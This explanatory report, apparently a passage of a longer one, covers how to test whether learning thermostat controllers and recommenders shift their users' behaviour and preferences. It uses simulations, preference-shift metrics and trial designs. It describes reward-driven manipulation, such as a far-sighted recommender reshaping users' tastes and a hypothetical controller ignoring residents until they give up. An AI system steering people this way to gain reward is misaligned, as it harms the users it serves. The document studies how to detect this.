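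Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, which helps a rival survive the next round of copying. With swapping, all the Q-learning runs passed. Population-based training nearly passed, but groups of 10 learners with copying at every step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

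A developer could rotate thermostats in training through copies of one simulated home in the same way. Rotation would be less suitable for different households. It did not reduce the shift in the researchers' simulated news recommender, where the copies became less alike and the best behaviour could differ between them. It could also fail if every home shares one policy, because the next thermostat to arrive would be the same learner and would still receive the benefit.

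A pass on this test means little for a controller meant to be far-sighted, because cooperating is correct for a learner that values later reward. Such a controller needs a test that includes an occupant.

### Measuring a change in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating how a recommender would change its users' tastes before anyone deploys it. Their measure compares how much users value the items they choose with how much they would have valued the same items if their tastes had developed differently:

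$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item chosen at step $t$, $u_t$ is the user's taste under the recommender, and the product of $x_t$ and $u_t$ is the item's value to the user. The baseline $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is either the user's original taste or the taste the user would have developed with a recommender that shows items at random. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender, so the researchers call changes under it natural shifts.

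The test used simulated users who became more predictable, and therefore easier to engage, when their tastes moved towards certain points. The "penalised" recommenders in the table were trained to score well on all three standards at once.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
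| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender scored highest when judged by its users' final tastes, but its recommendations had no value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted one shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the far-sighted recommender from shifting tastes, but reduced its value by 30 per cent when judged by current tastes. The paper describes the resulting engagement as "slightly lower", which seems to understate the drop.

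To get these figures, the researchers used the simulated users' true rules of behaviour, which nobody has for real people. They therefore also trained a neural network to imitate the users from 7,500 records of past interactions, and used it to train and evaluate new far-sighted recommenders. The network correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised recommender's total over the three standards at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, and its value by natural tastes at +1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. A learned model of users may therefore be good enough to choose between two controllers and still badly underestimate the harm the worse one does.

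For a thermostat, a fixed schedule is a better baseline than random temperatures, because living with random temperatures could itself change what people find comfortable. Suppose a simulated resident ends the winter preferring 19 °C, and the controller holds her room at 19 °C. A copy of her that spent the winter with the fixed schedule still prefers 21 °C. The room matches the resident's current preference but is two degrees too cold by the copy's. This gap measures how far the controller has shifted her preference, but not whether it was rewarded for doing so. Testing that requires the four-way comparison.

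### Fitting the occupant to data

Suman and colleagues did not fit occupant C to any real person, so real households may never have C's trouble with a controller. Thermostat records could be used to build more realistic simulated occupants. Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, used records from 27,764 ecobee thermostats whose owners had donated their data. People who changed the setting by 2 °F (1.1 °C) took about 30 minutes on average to do so, while those who changed it by 8 °F (4.4 °C) took about 15.

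A simple comfort limit can't explain the delay, because people would then react as soon as the room passed the limit. Sharma (2025), in *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications*, proposes that discomfort builds up until the person acts. With $g_k$ as the gap between the room and the person's comfort temperature at step $k$, the model is

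$$F_k = m_k\,(\alpha F_{k-1} + \beta g_k)$$

$F$ is the accumulated "thermal frustration", $\alpha$ is the share of earlier frustration that remains, and $\beta$ is the weight of the current gap. The factor $m_k$ is 1 when the sensor detects motion and 0 otherwise, so frustration drops to zero when nobody seems to be there. The person overrides the thermostat when $F$ exceeds a threshold.

With five-minute steps, $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 1$ and a threshold of 10, a gap of 8 °F leads to an override after 10 minutes and a gap of 2 °F after 35, which is roughly the pattern in the data. A gap of 1 °F never leads to an override, because frustration levels off at 10 without exceeding the threshold.

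Sharma fitted the model separately to each of 634 homes with at least 25 manual changes, trying many values of $\alpha$ and keeping the one that best predicted the overrides. Many overrides are habits, such as turning the heating down at bedtime, so Sharma also estimated how likely each one was to be routine and refitted the model without the ones that probably were.

The models still fit the data poorly. The area under the curve, one of the measures used, is usually scaled so that guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction 100. Without routine overrides, the frustration model scored 49.4, a model with fixed comfort limits 47.1 and one with a fixed delay 39.0. On a second measure, where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction 1, all three scored about 0.1. According to the thesis's abstract, frustration predicts overrides better than the alternatives, but according to its discussion, the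 results do not establish that it predicts them better than comfort limits do. The scoring was strict, since a prediction in the wrong five-minute interval counted as an error. Temperature is also only one of the reasons people act. In a three-month study of 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts, 47 per cent of the reasons people gave for their actions were at least partly unrelated to it.

More fundamentally, each fitted occupant has a fixed comfort temperature, memory and threshold, so a steering test can use it only for the frozen half of the four-way comparison. To make the occupant adaptable, the developer has to add a rule for how its comfort temperature falls or its threshold rises after weeks in a cool room, and the thesis doesn't estimate either change.

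A controller can exploit an occupant even when the occupant's behaviour is held fixed, for instance by keeping the room 1 °F too cold indefinitely. In earlier work included in the thesis, Sharma similarly suggests changing the setpoint during periods of high electricity demand, then restoring it when an override becomes likely. Such exploitation doesn't shift anyone's behaviour, so the four-way comparison would not detect it, but it would lower the occupant's own reward.

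Records also depend on the thermostat that was running when they were collected. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead a test, using simulated users of chatbots and recommenders. In the paper's example, one item leads to a purchase 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. An old recommender offers each equally often, so half of its users buy. A simulator is trained on those records, with each user labelled by whether they eventually bought. It then predicts a 50 per cent success rate, instead of 80 per cent, for a new recommender that always offers the better item, because the labels depend partly on which item the old recommender offered.

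*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately builds faults into simulated users, including this one. Dissatisfaction with an old system becomes a permanent trait, so the simulated user keeps demanding corrections from a new system that works. With thermostats, the fault could also have the opposite effect. Someone who had given up on a bad thermostat would appear in its log to have a very high threshold, and a simulated copy of her would tolerate almost anything.

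Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend giving simulated users only traits that were fixed before the interaction, and updating their mood step by step from what has happened so far. The frustration model already updates this way, but its thresholds would have to come from records made under several controllers.

### Many occupants, and what a pass means

A single average occupant would be a poor test subject. *Individual Data Sparsity in Smart Thermostat Big Data*, which uses data from more than 100,000 thermostats, found that one model for everybody predicted overrides extremely poorly, while dividing people into too many groups left too little data for each. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator for energy management in groups of buildings, instead groups homes by their temperature settings, then fits each group's chance of an override separately for summer, winter and the months between.

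Rare types of occupant matter because a controller may steer only them, as the chatbots studied by Williams and colleagues did with the 2 per cent of users who were gameable. If 2 per cent of occupants could be steered, a test with 50 randomly chosen occupants would have a 36 per cent chance of including none of them. The test would need 149 occupants to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

The occupants also need to differ in how readily they adapt. A thermostat with a daily discount factor of 0.9 gains by ignoring the invented resident only if her chance of giving up is above about 11 per cent per ignored day. Tests on residents with chances of up to 10 per cent would therefore find no steering, and neither would a one-week trial of a policy that ignores her. A developer can check whether a test misses steering by running it on a controller deliberately built to steer. If the test doesn't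 catch that controller, a pass by any other is very weak evidence that it doesn't steer.

Even a well-designed test covers only the controller as trained. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it has too little capacity or training, or by chance. A larger network or more training could change the result even if the reward stayed the same, so each new version needs its own test. If developers freeze the policy before installation, as in Madrid, the version they test is the one that runs in the house. The Indiana controller revised its model every midnight, so a test before installation would have covered only its first day.

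## How could a behaviour shift be measured in lived-in homes?

Researchers can randomly assign many households either a learning controller or a scripted one. The households with scripted controllers show roughly how the others would have behaved without the learning. This kind of trial estimates the average shift in behaviour, but it can't establish whether the controller changed a particular resident's behaviour.

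### How many homes a trial needs

Suppose the learning controller changes the number of manual overrides by 0.25 a day, about a seventh of the 1.7 a day in the California log. Researchers usually want a trial to have 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. Such a trial would detect a real effect of this size four times in five, and would report an effect one time in 20 if there were none.

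With separate groups, the number of homes in each group is

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times \sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the effect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the homes' averages. The 2.8 is 1.96 for the 5 per cent significance level plus 0.84 for the power. If $\sigma$ is 2 changes a day, the trial needs about 1,004 homes in each group, or 2,008 in total.

The cheaper design gives every home both controllers, one after the other, with half the homes starting on each. It compares each home with itself:

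$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times \sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

If $\sigma_d$, the standard deviation of the difference within a home, is 1, about 126 homes are enough. This smaller sample depends on households being consistent. With a standard deviation of 2 between homes, $\sigma_d$ is 1 only if homes' averages in the two periods have a correlation of 0.875. At a correlation of 0.5, the trial would need 502 homes.

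As a compromise, the researchers can run the scripted controller in every home for some weeks, then assign half the homes to the learning controller and adjust for how often each home made changes beforehand. No home has to switch back. If the correlation between how often homes make changes before and after assignment is 0.875, this design needs about 236 homes per group.

Switching between control strategies already works well for measuring energy use. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* tests a method that randomly chooses between the old and new control strategies, for example each day. In tests on records from 639 commercial buildings, with a simulated change of strategy, the method typically needed 36 weeks instead of the usual 104. Trials in real homes lose more days. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for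 Residential Air Conditioning* (2024) describes a trial that alternated two versions of a controller daily. Only 38 of its 60 days were usable, because of Wi-Fi faults, controller problems and days without predictive control.

In the Indiana trial, Mulayim and colleagues switched between ordinary operation and predictive control during the winter of 2022–23, but ran the reinforcement learner separately two years later. They estimated that the learner reduced heat-pump energy use by 20.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.6 to 38.3 per cent, and received three reports of discomfort while it ran. They did not measure habits, and one house could not have shown how a typical household's habits change.

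### When habits carry over

Switching between controllers works for measuring energy use because a heat pump responds to a new strategy within hours, but a person may still be following last month's routine. Suppose households make 1.5 manual changes a day with the script and 1.25 with the learning controller, so the true effect of the learning controller is −0.25 changes a day. Homes that start with the script show this difference correctly. In homes that start with the learning controller, the measured difference depends on how many manual changes people make after the switch to the script.

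| After the learning controller has gone | Changes a day with the script | Difference in these homes | Estimate from all homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old behaviour returns at once | 1.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| The new habit partly persists | 1.35 | −0.10 | −0.175 |
| The new habit fully persists | 1.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| People miss the learning and correct the script more | 2.00 | −0.75 | −0.50 |

The cheaper design underestimates a controller's influence most when that influence lasts. If the habit fully persists, the estimate is only half the true effect, and detecting this smaller figure would take 502 homes instead of 126.

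*Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) explains that randomising the order removes this bias only if the carry-over is the same in both directions. In its invented example, a company tests an opioid painkiller by switching patients between the drug and a placebo. Patients who take the placebo first are fine, but those who take the drug first suffer withdrawal pains during the placebo period. As a result, the drug appears to make pain worse, even though it relieves it.

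In simulations of switching trials, effects that carry over from one period to the next can cause large errors. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) includes a case where the whole effect of a treatment arrived one period late, and the simplest estimate missed all of it. If each unit had stayed on one treatment for 14 days, the estimate would have missed only about a fourteenth of the effect. In *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026), strong carry-over reversed the sign of the estimate.

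Ho and Min suggest comparing the groups in the first period, before anyone has switched, and checking whether the second period gives a similar result. But a trial with 126 homes is too small to check its main assumption this way. With only 63 homes in each group during the first period, it could reliably detect only a difference of about one change a day or larger, which is four times the effect it is designed to detect.

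The usual remedy is a washout period, in which researchers wait after each switch, or discard the data, until the earlier treatment has worn off. Drug trials can leave patients untreated during this period, but homes need heating in winter, so the washout would have to use the script or an ordinary dial. If habits took eight weeks to fade, then eight weeks with one controller, eight weeks of washout and eight with the other would fill 24 of the 26 weeks in a six-month heating season. Nobody knows how long such habits last, so the eight weeks would be a guess. Ho and Min also point out that not every change fades with time. For example, a resident who bought an electric blanket in November would still own it in March.

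Switching more often gives more assignments but leaves less time for habits to form. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that switchback trials can produce many observations but few independent assignments. Switching every fortnight gives a home 12 assignments in a 180-day winter, and discarding the first week after each switch removes half the data. Switching daily gives 180 assignments but no time for a habit to form.

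### Small random changes

Very short periods are useful for measuring immediate responses. Health researchers developed micro-randomised trials to do this for phone apps that send people prompts. The app decides at random, perhaps several times a day, whether to send a prompt or which one to send, and the researchers record what the person does soon afterwards. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (2025) uses data from HeartSteps, a trial of physical activity suggestions. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) covers sample sizes for trials with several options and a yes-or-no outcome. This suits a thermostat that can raise, hold or lower the temperature and a resident who either overrides it or doesn't.

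For example, the controller could choose a temperature as usual each evening, then lower it by half a degree with 50 per cent probability. Detecting the difference between a 30 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of an override, with 80 per cent power, would take about 1,250 evenings at each setting. One household would need 14 winters to provide that many evenings, but 14 households could provide them in a single winter if each evening were independent of the others.

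The coin toss also varies the gap between the room temperature and the resident's preference, which never changed in the drift example. But the trial measures her reaction that evening, not a change over the winter. If she objects to the half-degree cut in November and ignores it in March, she may have come to like a cooler room, given up on the dial, or put on a jumper. Homes with the scripted controller should get the same random cuts, since the cuts themselves could be why she stopped objecting.

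### Taking the controller away

To find out whether a habit outlasts the learning controller, the researchers have to remove the controller. For example, on 1 February they could switch all the learning homes to the script and compare them with homes that had the script from the start. Both groups then have the same controller and the same weather, so any remaining difference must come from the earlier months. Because this comparison is between homes, it needs either the larger sample or the compromise with a period of recording beforehand. The switch also has to leave some winter for the comparison, because heating habits can't be observed in summer.

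Some evidence suggests that energy habits can last. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (Brewer and Crozier, 2025) cites a study by Costa and Gerard in which households still used less energy up to nine years after a nine-month quota ended. As with the Oregon thermostats, researchers would need to clear the learned schedule on the day they remove the controller and count only what people do afterwards.

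Measuring a change in preference also requires giving residents a free choice. The researchers could pay for the heating for a few days and ask each resident to set whatever temperature feels best, starting from a different random temperature each day. The random start matters because the setting people find influences the one they choose. Brewer and Crozier cite an experiment in which factory defaults affected the temperatures people later chose at work. If chosen temperatures had a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, detecting a half-degree difference between the groups would take about 142 homes in each group.

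| Design | Change while the controller runs | Habit that outlasts it | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | Yes | Only if the controller is then removed | Only with a free choice at the end |
| Switching within homes | Yes, if habits fade quickly | No, and a lasting habit biases the result | No |
| Small random changes | The immediate reaction only | No | No, though a weaker reaction may be a hint |
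| Withdrawal from randomly assigned homes | No | Yes | Only with a free choice |

The best single trial would combine three of these methods, with separate groups in autumn, withdrawal in February and a free choice a few weeks later.

### Recording what people were doing

None of this would detect task switching, which thermostats don't record. One option is to fit the home with sensors and use software to infer the activity from the sequence of signals. In a case study of one studio flat, *TRACE* (2026) used eight motion sensors, 12 door and contact sensors, and four smart plugs on the stove, microwave, coffee maker and bedside lamp.

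This software is weakest when a resident switches activities, which is when it matters most. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LastAct* that researchers usually test such systems on recordings already cut into single activities. In a real home, the latest batch of signals may contain the end of cooking and the start of watching television. Their method tries to find the boundary between activities and ignore everything before it. On four public sets of smart-home recordings, it recognised the latest activity in mixed batches substantially better than other methods, and it was at least competitive on single-activity batches.

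Even a fairly accurate system could produce more false switches than real ones. Suppose it labels five hours of an evening in ten-minute steps and gets 90 per cent of the 30 steps right. Each of the three mistakes, if isolated in the middle of an activity, looks like two switches, one away and one back. That gives up to six false switches for someone who may have changed activity only three or four times. Errors that are equally common in both groups only make the effect harder to find, but they could bias the estimate if a cold room changes how people move about and so how often the system mislabels them.

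Behaviour shifts are even harder to measure in shared homes. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (2026) cites a review of 46 studies of health monitoring in smart homes. Few of the studies reported how accurately they detected more than one person, and no clinical study had properly tested in-home sensors in a realistic shared household.

The alternative is to ask people what they did. *Reliability and validity of time-use surveys in assessing 24-hour movement behaviors* compared motion tracker data with diaries in which participants described their activities in their own words for every ten minutes of four days. Le, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *A Context-Assisted, Semi-Automated Activity Recall Interface Allowing Uncertainty*, note that people usually remember the order of their activities but struggle with exact start and end times.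 Inexact times are less of a problem here than in most research, because a count of switches depends mainly on the order. Residents would also have to record whether they finished each activity and, if not, why.

Prompts on a phone or watch rely less on memory. Some watch prompts take only two or three seconds to answer, so researchers can send them several times an hour. But people answer more readily in some situations than in others, and each prompt is an interruption. Asking someone every ten minutes whether she is still reading may cause the switching that the trial is meant to count. Both groups should therefore get the same prompts, and no prompt should mention the heating until the end.

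Le and colleagues combine these methods. Their app suggested what the person was doing and let them correct the suggestion or mark a period as uncertain. To help people remember, it collected their location, phone use, heart rate, steps and calendar, and classified ten-second sound clips every fiveminutes without storing the audio. In tests with 11 people, and then with 14 over two weeks of normal life, the app took less time and gave more accurate records than standard recall methods.

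Recording people's activities at home is a lot of surveillance for a study of whether a thermostat changes habits such as reading. Sensors in a studio flat can reveal when someone sleeps, uses the bathroom or goes out, and they also record guests who never agreed to take part. Body cameras, which researchers treat as the best record of everyday activity, are even more intrusive. A trial could reduce the intrusion by recording activities in only some of the homes, for two weeks in autumn and two in February.

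### What thermostat logs show without a trial

Thermostat logs are much less intrusive and already cover thousands of homes. They can show a change in behaviour clearly if its cause has a known date. On 30 January 2019, a fire at a gas facility in Michigan threatened the gas supply during extreme cold. At 10.30 that evening, the state sent a phone alert asking everyone to lower their heating to 65 °F (18 °C). Brewer and Crozier compared the ecobee thermostat records of 3,036 Michigan households with those of 9,221 households in four neighbouring states, which had the same cold weather but no such appeal.

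Thermostat settings in Michigan fell by an average of 1.1 °F (0.6 °C) relative to the neighbours. In the eight hours before the alert, while the gas company was appealing by email and social media, only an additional 0.4 per cent of households complied. After the alert, the average was 14.2 per cent, and settings began to fall within five minutes. A similar cold spell ten days earlier, with no appeal, produced no such difference.

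The comparison with neighbouring states was essential for separating the effect of the appeal from the effect of the cold. During the emergency, the share of Michigan thermostats on a manual "hold", which overrides the schedule, rose 13 points, from 27 to 40 per cent. In the other states it rose from 28 to 38 per cent, which indicates that people in Michigan were mostly reacting to the cold.

A controller's influence can rarely be tied to such a date. It may build up over months, and it begins when the thermostat arrives, just as the household also gets an app and a new interest in the heating. People who buy a learning thermostat also differ from those who don't. A software update that switched on a learning feature would be more like the Michigan alert, especially if the maker released it to homes in random order.

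The largest collections of thermostat records span years. In the 2026 conference paper *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues studied 1,263 California homes chosen to represent 15,521 in ecobee's data-donation programme. The records cover 2017 to 2025 at five-minute intervals and include setpoints, indoor temperature, humidity, running times and the names people gave their schedules. A few names, such as "yoga" and "movie time", refer to planned activities, but they don't show whether anyone did them.

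In 63.4 per cent of the homes, occupants used only the factory schedules, and their settings did not drift over the nine years, even during the pandemic in 2020. If only the remaining homes responded to a learning controller, the number of manual changes in each would have to shift by about 0.7 a day to move the average across all homes by 0.25. A trial should therefore plan to analyse the more active households separately.

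Another group, made up of 28 homes that lowered their heating sharply at night, resembles the drift example. Its indoor temperature fell from about 70 °F (21 °C) in 2017 to 67–68 °F (about 20 °C) by 2023–2025. Méndez and colleagues suggest that occupants may have gradually adapted to cooler rooms, but they don't claim to know the cause. Nine years of data can't establish it, because nobody assigned the controllers or settings at random.

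### Tracing a shift to the reward

A shift in a well-run trial would still not show that the controller was steering residents. To test that, researchers would have to vary what the controller is rewarded for. They could train four versions in the same simulated homes, freeze them, and assign them at random. Two would be penalised for actual overrides, and two only for the overrides that a fixed model of each resident predicts. In each pair, one version would be trained to maximise short-term reward and the other long-term reward.

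Suppose that, compared with the script, manual changes fall by 0.1 a day in three of the groups and by 0.4 a day in homes with the far-sighted controller that is penalised for actual overrides. The fall of 0.1 would be an effect of having any of these controllers. The extra 0.3 would appear only where the controller could gain from a later fall in overrides, which is the pattern expected if the controller were steering users. It would not be evidence of harm, because the controller might have reduced overrides by heating the rooms better. Comfort ratings, room temperatures and the free choice in February would help to show whether users were satisfied or resigned.

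If all four groups changed equally, the result would not rule out steering, because some ways of influencing a user increase the reward immediately. The researchers would also need to check that the four versions of the controller behave differently. Two rewards can lead to nearly the same policy, and randomly assigning them would then not test whether the choice of reward affects users.

This kind of evidence requires many homes because the quantity of interest is a difference between two differences. With the earlier figures, detecting a value of 0.25 takes about 8,000 homes in total, or about 1,900 after adjusting for data recorded beforehand. Testing the controllers on simulated occupants first would help the researchers choose versions that are likely to differ.

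Households would also have to agree to this. A controller trained to ignore people until they give up should not run in anyone's home without a minimum temperature, a simple way to leave the study and close monitoring for discomfort. The researchers could tell participants that their heating settings will vary without saying which change in behaviour they are looking for. They should include people who leave the study in the analysis as far as possible, since those most bothered by a cold room are the most likely to leave.

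### Who could run such a test

Thermostat makers are best placed to measure a behaviour shift because they can assign software at random to thousands of homes and already hold the logs. Google has measured its Seasonal Savings program in dozens of randomised trials. But a maker has little reason to publish a finding that its product wears its users down. Utilities and energy agencies have also run such trials, as in Oregon, but they are mostly interested in energy use.

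Independent researchers would have to gain access to a maker's devices or install their own. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up their learning controller in another house would take about six days of work. At that rate, 126 homes would take one engineer about 750 working days, or roughly three years. Existing data are no substitute, and they are also scarce. Méndez and colleagues know of only one maker, ecobee, that shares records from individual thermostats for research.

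A single household could toss a coin each week to decide whether to leave the controller's learning on. If it made an average of 1.7 manual changes a day, varying only by chance, it would need around 850 days, or almost five winters, to detect a shift of 0.25 changes a day. The household would also know which setting was on, which could itself affect its behaviour.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for households to contribute data to a study. Users of a connected product can obtain, free of charge, the data it generates and can have the data holder pass them to a third party, such as a university. For a thermostat, this should cover temperatures, settings and manual changes. The right of access generally doesn't extend to information the company derives from those data, so a user probably couldn't demand the controller's reward function or its learned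 estimates. The Act also doesn't require makers to assign anything at random, so it doesn't provide a comparison group.

The EU AI Act would cover only an extreme case. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission accepts in its non-binding guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to.

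A living room that is half a degree too cool would hardly count as significant harm. The harm might be significant if a frail person stopped asking for heat because the thermostat kept undoing their corrections, but a regulator would also have to show that this was a manipulative technique and not just bad control. Proving that people would otherwise have decided differently would require the same comparison as the trials, with similar homes that had a scripted controller.
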